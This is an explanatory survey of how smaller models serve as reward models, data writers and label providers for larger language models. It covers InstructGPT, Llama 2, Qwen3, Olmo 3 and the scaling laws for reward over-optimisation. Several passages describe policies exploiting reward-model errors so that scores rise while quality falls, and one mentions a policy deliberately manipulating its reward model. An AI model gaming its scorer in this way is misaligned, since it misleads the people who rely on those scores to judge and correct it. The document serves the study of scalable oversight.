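# Small language models as reward models, data generators and weak supervisors for larger models

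## How a small model can help train a larger one

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training one requires a signal that separates good output from bad, which usually comes from people or from a model at least as capable as the one being trained. A smaller model can also provide this signal by scoring the larger model's outputs, writing text for it to learn from, or labeling examples for it. A small model in any of these roles is a weak supervisor, and the larger model is its student.

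Chen and Varoquaux (2024), in *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era*, point out that there is no accepted threshold for a "small" model and define the term by comparison. BERT, with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), is small beside an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which is itself small beside GPT-4. A weak supervisor can therefore be quite capable, since it only has to be weaker than its student. The obvious worry is that the student will pick up the supervisor's mistakes.

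### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) classes this as self-supervised learning, because the correct answers come from the text itself rather than from human labels. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained model on a far smaller dataset so that, for example, it answers a question instead of continuing it.

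Small models can help during pretraining, for instance by filtering out low-quality web pages. But most weak supervision happens during fine-tuning, when the larger model already has abilities that the smaller one lacks. The smaller model's supervision may only need to elicit those abilities.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups the work after pretraining into three methods. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference fine-tuning, it shifts toward responses that people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it receives a reward for correct answers, and a verifier (a program or a model) checks whether they are correct. A small model can write the example responses, predict the preferences or serve as the verifier.

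### Scoring outputs

The best-known scoring method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the larger model, called the policy, learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

A reward model is usually a language model with a different output layer. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), describes removing the layer that produces next-token probabilities and training the network to output one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Generative reward models instead write their evaluation as text, sometimes after reasoning.

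To turn comparisons into numbers, the standard method assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. Write $y_w$ for the response the person preferred and $y_l$ for the other. The reward model then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

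If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the model assigns that preference a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the probability or the loss, so a reward of 3 means little without other responses' scores to compare it with.

The policy $\pi$ then maximises expected reward minus a penalty:

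$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\,y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model the policy started from, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from it. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to that of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so a response that has become ten times more likely gets a penalty of about $2.3\beta$. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

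The penalty is needed because training searches for responses with high scores, including bad responses that the reward model overrates. Misjudging one response in ten might be tolerable if the errors fell at random on whatever the policy writes, but training steers the policy towards the overrated ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) connects this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Training the policy too hard against the reward model leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. This can also happen without reinforcement learning, when one samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the top score.

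Gao and colleagues give a toy case that makes the mechanism concrete. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. When selection pushes the score up by one point, true quality rises by only

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points, which is half a point if the two variances are equal. In this case quality still never falls. For an actual decline the errors must have some other structure, such as a kind of response that the reward model overrates badly and that the starting model almost never wrote.

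Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the best policy under the RLHF objective determines the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, and so they could put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

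Training on this loss makes the better response in each preference pair more likely and the worse one less likely. The adjustments are largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

A small model can supply the preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO) by marking which of two responses is better. When it makes a mistake, it labels the worse response as the better one. In basic DPO, the dataset is complete before training begins, so the larger model can't learn to exploit new mistakes by the small model, but it will learn any pattern shared by the mistakes already in the data.

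### Writing training data

A supervisor that scores only has to recognise good work. One that writes training data has to produce it, at least some of the time. For problems with known answers, such as school mathematics, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Sample several solutions to each problem from the small model, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
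2. Compare each final answer with the known one and discard the solutions that got it wrong.
3. Fine-tune the student on the rest, raising the probability it assigns to each surviving solution, reasoning included.

The filter allows a model that fails most of its attempts to contribute the few that are correct. Bansal and colleagues use the term "coverage" for the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

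Filtering solutions by their final answer leaves two kinds of error in the data. Some solutions reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, such as a calculation in which two sign mistakes cancel, and the larger model learns from the faulty steps. The data is also skewed toward easier problems, because any problem the small model never solves drops out. This skew is easy to miss because checking individual examples won't reveal it.

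Many tasks have no known answer to check the small model's output against. The simplest option is then to train the student on everything the small model writes, including its errors. A scorer can replace the answer check, but its errors also affect which text the student is trained on.

### Labelling examples

In the third role the small model supplies only the answer, for example "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The usual experimental set-up comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still follows it:

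1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on examples with true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Run it on new examples and record its predictions. These are the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the new examples with the weak labels in place of the true ones. This is the student.

For comparison, the experimenters also fine-tune a copy of the large model on true labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling.

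When a small model supervises a larger one, some of its labels are wrong, and the effect depends on which ones. If the errors fell on random examples, they would contain no pattern to learn, and a larger model with enough data could average them out. But a small model's errors depend on the example. It may label every sarcastic review positive, and the larger model can learn that sarcastic means positive. The main uncertainty in weak supervision is whether the larger model learns that rule or the intended one.

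### Why use a weaker supervisor at all

The usual reason to use a small model is that it takes less computation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a forward pass, which runs the network once over a token, takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations for a model with $N$ parameters. *CWM* (2025), the report on an open coding model, explains that each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about $6N$ operations per token.

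A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the size InstructGPT used, needs about 12 billion operations per token. One with 175 billion parameters, the size of InstructGPT's largest policy, needs about 350 billion, roughly 29 times as many.

The saving on a whole training run is smaller than 29-fold, because the policy has to run too. For each token of a response, a policy of size $N$ spends about $2N$ operations on writing it and $6N$ on learning from it, and the frozen starting model spends $2N$ on the KL penalty. InstructGPT's training algorithm also used a value function, a second network that predicts the reward to expect. Ouyang and colleagues initialised it from the reward model, so it had the same size $M$. The reward model costs $2M$ per token, and the value function about $8M$ to run and train. The total is then about $10N + 10M$:

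| Size of reward model and value function | Operations per response token, 175B policy |
|---|---|
| 6B | about 1,810 billion |
| 175B | about 3,500 billion |

The small scorer therefore roughly halves the compute. In an algorithm without a value function, it would save about 16%. These rough counts leave out the prompt, the memory each network occupies, the differences between chips, and a part of the forward pass that grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore that part because their texts were short, but in a model of standard shape with an internal width of 4,096 it equals the $2N$ term at about 49,000 tokens.

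A smaller model can generate more solutions than a larger one with the same amount of compute. If both models write solutions of similar length, a 9-billion-parameter model produces three for every one from a 27-billion-parameter model. Bansal and colleagues call a comparison at this ratio compute-matched, and it's the fair one for anyone with a fixed amount of compute. Three attempts from the weaker model may well solve more problems than one from the stronger model, depending on how much weaker it is.

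The other reason to use a small model is to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. People currently supervise AI systems by judging their outputs, which works as long as they can tell good from bad. Burns and colleagues consider a system that writes a million lines of complicated code that no human reviewer can properly check. People would be weak supervisors of such a system. Nobody can yet test this directly, so OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) proposes a small model as a stand-in for the human and a large model as a stand-in for the more capable system.

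The analogy is imperfect, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. Today's large models learned from text by people who could do the tasks, so the right behaviour may be unusually easy to bring out. Future models will probably represent human errors in detail, which could make a human supervisor's mistakes easier to imitate than a small model's are now. For both reasons, success with small models could overstate how well human supervision will work.

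The two reasons lead to different experiments. Researchers who want to save money have a stronger supervisor available and want to know how much quality they lose by using the cheap one, while those studying how to supervise superhuman systems assume that no stronger supervisor exists.

### Four meanings of "suffices"

That difference is one source of confusion in claims that a weak supervisor is "good enough". Such a claim can mean at least four things:

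1. The student improves on its own starting point.
2. The student beats its supervisor.
3. The student does as well as it would have with a stronger supervisor at equal cost.
4. The student reaches the strong ceiling.

Suppose a student model gets 55% on a classification task before training and 72% after training on labels from a weak supervisor that gets 60%. The ceiling is 80%, and spending the same budget on fewer labels from a larger supervisor would have brought the student to 75%. The weak supervisor is good enough to improve the student and to help it surpass the supervisor's own accuracy, but not to bring it to the ceiling or to match what the larger supervisor would have achieved on the same budget.

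A large model can beat its supervisor even if training made it worse. For example, it might get 70% right before any fine-tuning and 68% after training on labels from a supervisor that gets 60% right. The large model's accuracy before fine-tuning is therefore worth reporting, even where the headline comparison is with the supervisor.

Whether the student outperforms its supervisor is a better test for some roles than for others. With weak labels, the supervisor and student do the same task, so their accuracies can be compared directly. A reward model that outputs only a single number doesn't write responses, so it can't be compared with the policy in this way. For reward models, it is more useful to compare the trained policy with its starting point and with what a larger reward model would have achieved.

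For the distance between supervisor and ceiling, Burns and colleagues introduced the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

In the example, PGR is $(72-60)/(80-60) = 0.6$, so the student closed 60% of the gap between its supervisor and its ceiling. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its supervisor, and 1 means weak labels worked as well as true ones.

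PGR is negative when a student performs worse than its supervisor, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) treats as a failure in its own right. Xiao and Zhu's version of the formula replaces negative values with 0, so a student that matched its supervisor gets the same score as one that fell well short of it.

PGR is also unstable when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, one percentage point of noise in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5. The formula also doesn't include the student's starting point, so the student that fell from 70% to 68% would still get a PGR of 0.4 under an 80% ceiling. Finally, measuring the ceiling requires true labels. Researchers have them in experiments, but nobody could compute PGR for tasks where no human can check the answers.

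## What published training recipes do

Many published reports on how a language model was trained name the model that scored the policy's responses or wrote its training data. Some developers use a supervisor smaller than the policy, but many recent recipes use a scorer at least as large as the policy, or replace the scorer with a program when answers can be checked automatically.

### InstructGPT's 6B reward model

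In the clearest example of a small reward model, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used a single 6-billion-parameter model to score InstructGPT policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They avoided a 175-billion-parameter reward model because it needed more compute and its training tended to be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value function. Using one reward model also made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

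The InstructGPT paper suggests that a 175B reward model might reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, and so might predict people's choices better. In preliminary experiments, though, the 6B reward models "led to equally strong PPO models" (PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm used). The paper gives no figures for these experiments and no other evidence that using the smaller reward model didn't reduce quality.

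In a cross-validation test, the reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. The training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a training labeller's choice about as well as another training labeller would have.

A larger model could still have done better. If labellers choose independently and, on any one comparison, all have the same probability of preferring the first response, an agreement rate of 72.6% puts the best achievable accuracy between about 73% and 84%. It is about 73% if some comparisons are obvious and labellers choose at random on the rest, and about 84% if all comparisons are equally hard. The 6B model could have been at the limit or as much as 11 points below it.

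The policies improved a great deal. Labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT model's responses to those of the original 175B GPT-3 about 85% of the time. This figure includes the effect of fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations, which came before the reward model was used.

### The case for a larger reward model

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, contains the main argument against a small reward model. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and started both from checkpoints (saved versions) of the chat model so that they would contain the same knowledge. If a reward model lacks knowledge that the chat model has, it may fail to detect made-up claims, and training will then favour hallucinations. A reward model with little legal knowledge, for example, can score an invented court case only by how convincing it sounds.

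Meta also found that larger reward models were generally more accurate when trained on a similar amount of data. The team expected any gain in reward model accuracy to improve the chat model, other things being equal. This is hard to reconcile with the InstructGPT result, in which a reward model with potentially higher loss produced equally good policies. Neither team published training runs that would resolve the disagreement.

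Meta trained Llama 2 policies with 7B, 13B, 34B and 70B parameters, but its account of reward modelling doesn't match reward-model sizes to policy sizes. For rejection sampling, the team drew several responses to each prompt, scored them with the best reward model available at the time, and trained on the highest-scoring one. It sampled only from the 70B policy, then fine-tuned the smaller policies on the selected responses.

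Even these reward models were often wrong. The helpfulness model agreed with Meta's annotators on 63.2% of the helpfulness comparisons. Its accuracy was 80.7% where the annotators judged one response significantly better, but 54.7%, barely above chance, where they saw almost no difference. The overall figure depends heavily on how many close pairs the test contains, so the gap between 63.2% and InstructGPT's 72.4% is not evidence about the effect of model size.

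Google DeepMind trained *Gemma 2* (2024) with a reward model "an order of magnitude larger than the policy". The policies had 2B, 9B and 27B parameters. The report doesn't give the reward model's exact size or explain why it was chosen. If the phrase means ten times larger for every policy, the reward model for the 27B policy had roughly 270B parameters. A larger model also wrote most of the example responses for fine-tuning.

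The difference is probably due in part to which other models each developer had. Google had much larger models that could supervise the small Gemma 2 models. In the InstructGPT study, the 175B policy was the largest model, so its reward model could only be the same size or smaller.

### Who scores the policy now

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) also used a reward model larger than the policy in Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade*, training 8B and 14B policies against a 72B reward model. They chose that size after comparing reward models from 7B upwards. They removed the KL penalty, which makes training depend more on the reward model, and found larger reward models more resilient to unfamiliar responses.

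For its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia moved to a generative reward model built on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507. It compares every pair of responses to a prompt instead of scoring each response separately, as a conventional reward model does. Eight responses would require 28 comparisons instead of eight scores.

"Smaller" is ambiguous when a model is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's flagship policy, Qwen3-235B-A22B, had 235B parameters, 22B of them active (the "A22B" in its name). One of its scorers was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older model that uses all of its 72B parameters for every token. The scorer has less than a third of the policy's parameters but needs over three times as much arithmetic per token.

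The scorer was less capable than the policy it judged. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, it scored 18.9%, while the finished policy scored 40.1% without extended reasoning and 85.7% with it. But the Qwen team gave the scorer a reference answer for each question, so it only had to compare the policy's response with that answer. The team used this scorer because strict rules reject some correct answers in unexpected formats.

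For open-ended requests without a reference answer, the team trained a separate reward model on human preferences. The report doesn't give its size. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports a 72B reward model for the preceding generation, the same size as the largest dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) in that series.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, scores responses with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an existing 8B reward model that anyone can download. The developers trained the policy on its own fresh responses and collected no new human labels. The choice of prompts mattered a lot. Prompts from the HelpSteer3 dataset were so broad and complex that responses to them were hard for the reward model to score consistently. Training on another prompt set without filtering it noticeably damaged the policy's other abilities, especially coding.

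Wang and colleagues had the same problem with a reward model nine times as large. Prompts unlike those in its training data could make the policy's training unstable or even collapse, so they drew their prompts from the reward model's dataset. They also removed math prompts, because including them had lowered the score on the 2025 AIME by 2% in early experiments. In both recipes, the reward model was good enough only on prompts that the developers had chosen to suit it.

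### Replacing the reward model

Many developers no longer use a learned model to score the policy on mathematics and code. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero reasoning model with one reward for correct answers and another for putting the reasoning in the required format. Wang and colleagues used rules to check mathematical answers and ran the policy's programs to check code. For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind combined rewards from running code and from known mathematical answers with reward models trained on human feedback (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025).

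A rule that compares two numbers is far simpler than any language model, but it isn't a weak supervisor in the usual sense, because one of the numbers is the correct answer. We can infer little from its success about whether a small model could replace it where no correct answer is available.

A policy can also judge its own responses to questions that rules can't settle. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own verdicts, combined by voting, as feedback on open-ended questions. On RewardBench, a test of whether a model picks the better of two responses, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0 with a single verdict and 89.6 with a majority of six. Voting removes some of the randomness in the verdicts, but it can't remove a mistaken preference that the model expresses every time, and that preference would feed back into training.

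DeepSeek has kept a learned scorer for tasks that are hard to verify. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a technical blog post about the V4 models, describes it as a generative reward model. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. DeepSeek trained specialist models for different domains, then taught a single model to reproduce their skills.

### Small models as writers

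Qwen3's training also used a smaller model to generate data. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen team fine-tuned the flagship on worked solutions from QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model. They removed solutions with wrong final answers, heavy repetition or signs of guessing, among other faults. Human annotators checked the responses to problems that QwQ-32B repeatedly failed to solve.

The flagship model overtook QwQ-32B, the smaller model whose solutions it had trained on, only during reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B scored 79.5% on the 2024 AIME. The flagship scored 70.1% after training on QwQ-32B's solutions, and reached 85.1% after 170 steps of reinforcement learning against verifiers. The team had intended this, and kept the first stage short so that it wouldn't limit what the model could learn later.

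The Qwen3 team used distillation for its smaller models, training them to match the outputs of larger Qwen3 models. This took about a tenth of the computing time of the full four-stage process and gave better results in preliminary experiments.

A small model can also supply the rejected responses in preference data. For many of the DPO preference pairs in *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The developers assumed that the larger model's response was better, so nobody had to judge the two. This approach, called delta learning, relies on the difference in quality between the responses. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports small and mixed benchmark changes from pairs of this kind.

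Larger models tend to write longer responses, so a policy trained on these pairs could learn to prefer length. The Olmo developers limited the length difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn parts of the data. They also had GPT models judge another set of pairs. At first, these pairs brought no gain and even hurt performance compared with the older Olmo 2 data, so the developers deliberately made the rejected responses worse.

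Wang and colleagues did almost the reverse when they made extra training data for their reward model. They took good responses from the weaker of two DeepSeek models and got bad ones from the stronger by having it answer a slightly different question. Ordinary bad responses would have been too easy to spot. The Olmo developers wanted a clear difference between the responses in a pair for the policy to learn from, while Wang and colleagues wanted the reward model to learn a difficult distinction.

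### The recipes side by side

| Policy | Helper | What the helper does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT: 1.3B, 6B, 175B | 6B reward model | Scores responses | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Llama 2-Chat: 7B, 13B, 34B, 70B | Two reward models from chat-model checkpoints; sizes not matched to policies | Score helpfulness and safety | *Llama 2* |
| Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | Reward model about ten times the policy's size; exact size not given | Scores responses | *Gemma 2* |
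| Qwen2.5 series: largest dense model 72B | 72B reward model | Scores responses | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3 flagship: 235B, 22B active | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Scores responses against a reference answer | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3 flagship | Reward model; size not given | Scores open-ended responses | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3 flagship | QwQ-32B | Writes the first reasoning examples | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
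| DeepSeek-V3: 671B, 37B active | The policy itself, with voting | Judges open-ended responses | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Nemotron-Cascade: 8B, 14B | 72B reward model | Scores responses outside mathematics and code | Wang and colleagues |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Generative reward model: 235B, 22B active | Compares pairs of responses | *Nemotron-Cascade 2* |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Qwen3 0.6B | Writes rejected responses | *Olmo 3* |
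| Rufus-Air | 8B reward model | Scores responses | *Rufus-Air* |

### What recipes can establish

A recipe can show that a set-up works. InstructGPT shows that a training process using a 6B reward model can greatly improve a 175B policy, which wasn't obvious beforehand. This is the first of the four meanings of "suffices", improvement on the starting point, but the improvement comes from the whole process and can't be credited to the reward model alone.

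Testing whether a larger reward model would have done better requires a second run with the same policy, data and amount of training, changing only the reward model. Such runs are expensive, and developers rarely publish them. InstructGPT's preliminary experiments may have come close, but without figures nobody can tell how large a difference they could have detected. Wang and colleagues did publish a size comparison, but only for policies of at most 14B parameters.

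Reward model benchmarks may help rule out a bad reward model, but they are a poor way to choose between two decent ones. The Qwen team concluded that a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a better policy after training. Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but that the top scorer didn't always produce the best one.

Published recipes are also a selected sample. A developer who got a poor policy from a small reward model would probably have changed the recipe before release, and might mention the failure only in passing or not at all. The number of reports that use small supervisors is therefore weak evidence of how often they work.

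The sample is also skewed towards open models. Apart from InstructGPT, the recipes in the table come from developers who released their models' weights or aimed to share their methods. Developers of closed models now disclose little about their reward models, including their sizes. Their policy models may be the ones for which a stronger supervisor is hardest to find, so little has been published about the cases where evidence on weak supervision would be most useful.

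## Reward model size, measured with a reference judge or benchmarks

Developers rarely publish training runs that differ only in the reward model, but researchers have done such runs with small policies. To compare the results, they need a measure of quality other than the reward model's own score, which training inflates. Most research groups can't afford enough human judgements to track quality through dozens of runs, so some studies have a larger model do the grading, and others test the trained policy on benchmarks.

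### The reference-judge design

Gao and colleagues had a larger model do the grading in their 2022 study of over-optimisation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a large reward model as the reference judge, and treat its scores as true quality.
2. Sample pairs of responses and have the reference judge mark the better one in each pair.
3. Train smaller reward models on these labels.
4. Train a policy against one of the smaller reward models, without giving it the reference judge's scores.
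5. Grade the policy's responses with the reference judge at regular points during training.

The reference judge can grade any number of responses, so researchers can plot its score alongside the smaller reward model's score throughout the run and see where over-optimisation begins. They can also change the reward model's size while keeping everything else fixed.

The drawback is that this method measures quality as agreement with the reference judge. If the judge overrates confident nonsense, the smaller reward models will learn to overrate it too, and a policy that writes more of it will seem better. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

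### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as the reference judge. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the judge's labels. Their main policy had 1.2 billion parameters.

In one of the paper's examples, the policy answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times, and a 12-million-parameter reward model picked the answer it scored highest. From 10 answers it picked "A sponge", which the reference judge scored at 0.48, where 0 is the starting policy's average. From 100 answers it picked one about a tornado. The small reward model scored that answer at 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, but the reference judge scored it at −0.34, a typical result of over-optimisation. From 30,000 answers it picked one about a pothole, which the reference judge mistakenly scored at 0.55, above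 the correct answer, "A sponge".

Results for one question jump around like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues plotted the average reference score $R$ against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting model. For picking the best of $n$ responses (best-of-$n$) and for reinforcement learning (RL), they fitted

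$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves early on, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. Each of the two methods has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, without a theory to support them. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 6, and it then successfully predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10. The RL formula probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

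The best place to stop is the peak of each curve. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a reward of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a reward of $\beta d$.

When Gao and colleagues enlarged the reward model, $\beta$ fell smoothly for both methods. For RL they could keep $\alpha$ the same at every size, so on this fit the whole benefit of a larger reward model comes from a smaller $\beta$. Some invented constants show what this means. Let $\alpha = 1$ for two reward models, with $\beta = 0.5$ for the smaller and $\beta = 0.4$ for the larger:

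| | Smaller reward model, $\beta = 0.5$ | Larger reward model, $\beta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at $d = 1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reward at $d = 2$ | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| Peak | $d = 2.72$, reward 1.36 | $d = 4.48$, reward 1.79 |
| Reward at $d = 4.48$ | 1.12 | 1.79 |

At $d = 1$ the two reward models give the same result, so an experimenter who stopped there would conclude that size doesn't matter. This may partly explain why InstructGPT's 6B reward model seemed to do as well as larger ones, although nobody has published the measurements needed to check. With longer training, the larger model gives a better result. Training against the smaller model as far as is useful with the larger one gives 1.12, which is worse than stopping early.

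Gao and colleagues suggest that the two constants reflect different kinds of error. Random noise in the reward model's scores slows the improvement and so lowers $\alpha$. The eventual decline, and so $\beta$, comes mostly from responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it improves the answer.

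In these experiments, adding a KL penalty didn't raise the reference score reached at a given KL divergence. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Another possible remedy is to retrain the small reward model on fresh labels as the policy changes. If the constants stay the same from round to round and the distances add up, splitting a run into $k$ equal rounds raises the final reward by $\beta d \log k$. With the smaller reward model in the table, two rounds would raise the reward at $d = 2.72$ from 1.36 to 2.30, more than the larger model achieves in one round. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but didn't test it.

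### Size and the amount of training data

A larger reward model needs enough labeled comparisons to be useful. With fewer than about 2,000, Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance at every size. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going through the same 2,000 four times didn't.

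Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much the data should matter. In their model, each response has a true quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The labels compare $M$ pairs of responses, and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point. Its gain in quality is then at most roughly

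$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log M\}},$$

leaving aside a factor for how many of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. The best of $m$ random draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above average, and $M$ comparisons carry information about at most $2M$ responses. No reward model of any size can get more out of the labels than they contain.

In this model, the sensible KL divergence grows with $\log M$, so having ten times as many comparisons raises it by only about 2.3. Training beyond that point mostly exploits the reward model's errors.

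Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by training reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 labels from a 70B reference judge. Each reward model then chose among up to 8,192 responses from a 4B model. The best reference score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$ for all three sizes. For the 0.6B model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root. They did not train a policy, and the result may not hold for one that moves far from its starting point.

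### Larger policies didn't over-optimise more

Gao and colleagues trained 1.2B and 6B policies against the same 12-million-parameter reward model and found no sign that the larger policy exploited the reward model's mistakes sooner. The 6B policy began with a higher reference score and gained less from training, but both policies' reference scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the reference score was also nearly the same for both policies. Results were similar with a 3B reward model.

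This is encouraging for small reward models, since the 6B policy was 500 times larger than the 12-million-parameter reward model. But Gao and colleagues point out that two policy sizes can't establish a trend. They also expected their curves to stop holding if a policy could deliberately manipulate its reward model, which their policies could not do.

### Generative reward models of different sizes

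The reward models in those experiments scored each response with a single number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied the reference-judge design to generative reward models that compare two responses. All the models came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and the task was writing short stories.

The reference judge was a 32B model fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, labelled by the votes on each story. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled about 21,800 pairs to train smaller judges of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B.

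Raychev and colleagues trained two judges at each size. They fine-tuned an answer-only judge, which writes just its verdict, on the reference judge's verdicts. They trained a reasoning judge, which writes out its reasoning before answering, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

The policies had 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B or 8B parameters and learned through online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare. The judge model judged each pair in both orders, and the training program dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. This guards against a judge that favours whichever story comes first.

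Every ten training steps, Raychev and colleagues saved some of the policy's stories. They had the reference judge compare these with other stories and converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. To limit the effect of a lucky result, they averaged the five highest ratings in each run.

#### The effect of judge size

With a 4B policy and answer-only judges, the average rating rose from 1,467 with a 4B judge to 1,513 with an 8B judge and 1,630 with a 14B judge, so using a judge larger than the policy still helped. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, where the rating was higher with the 8B judge (1,488) than with the 14B judge (1,437).

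Raychev and colleagues also fitted a formula to all the runs. For answer-only judges, Elo rose by about 136 points with each doubling of judge size and about 176 with each doubling of policy size. By this formula, replacing a 4B judge with a 0.6B one lowers a policy's Elo by about 370 points, so the policy would lose nearly nine in ten comparisons with a same-sized policy trained with the 4B judge. The formula has six constants for only 16 runs, so it summarizes these results but is a poor guide to other sizes.

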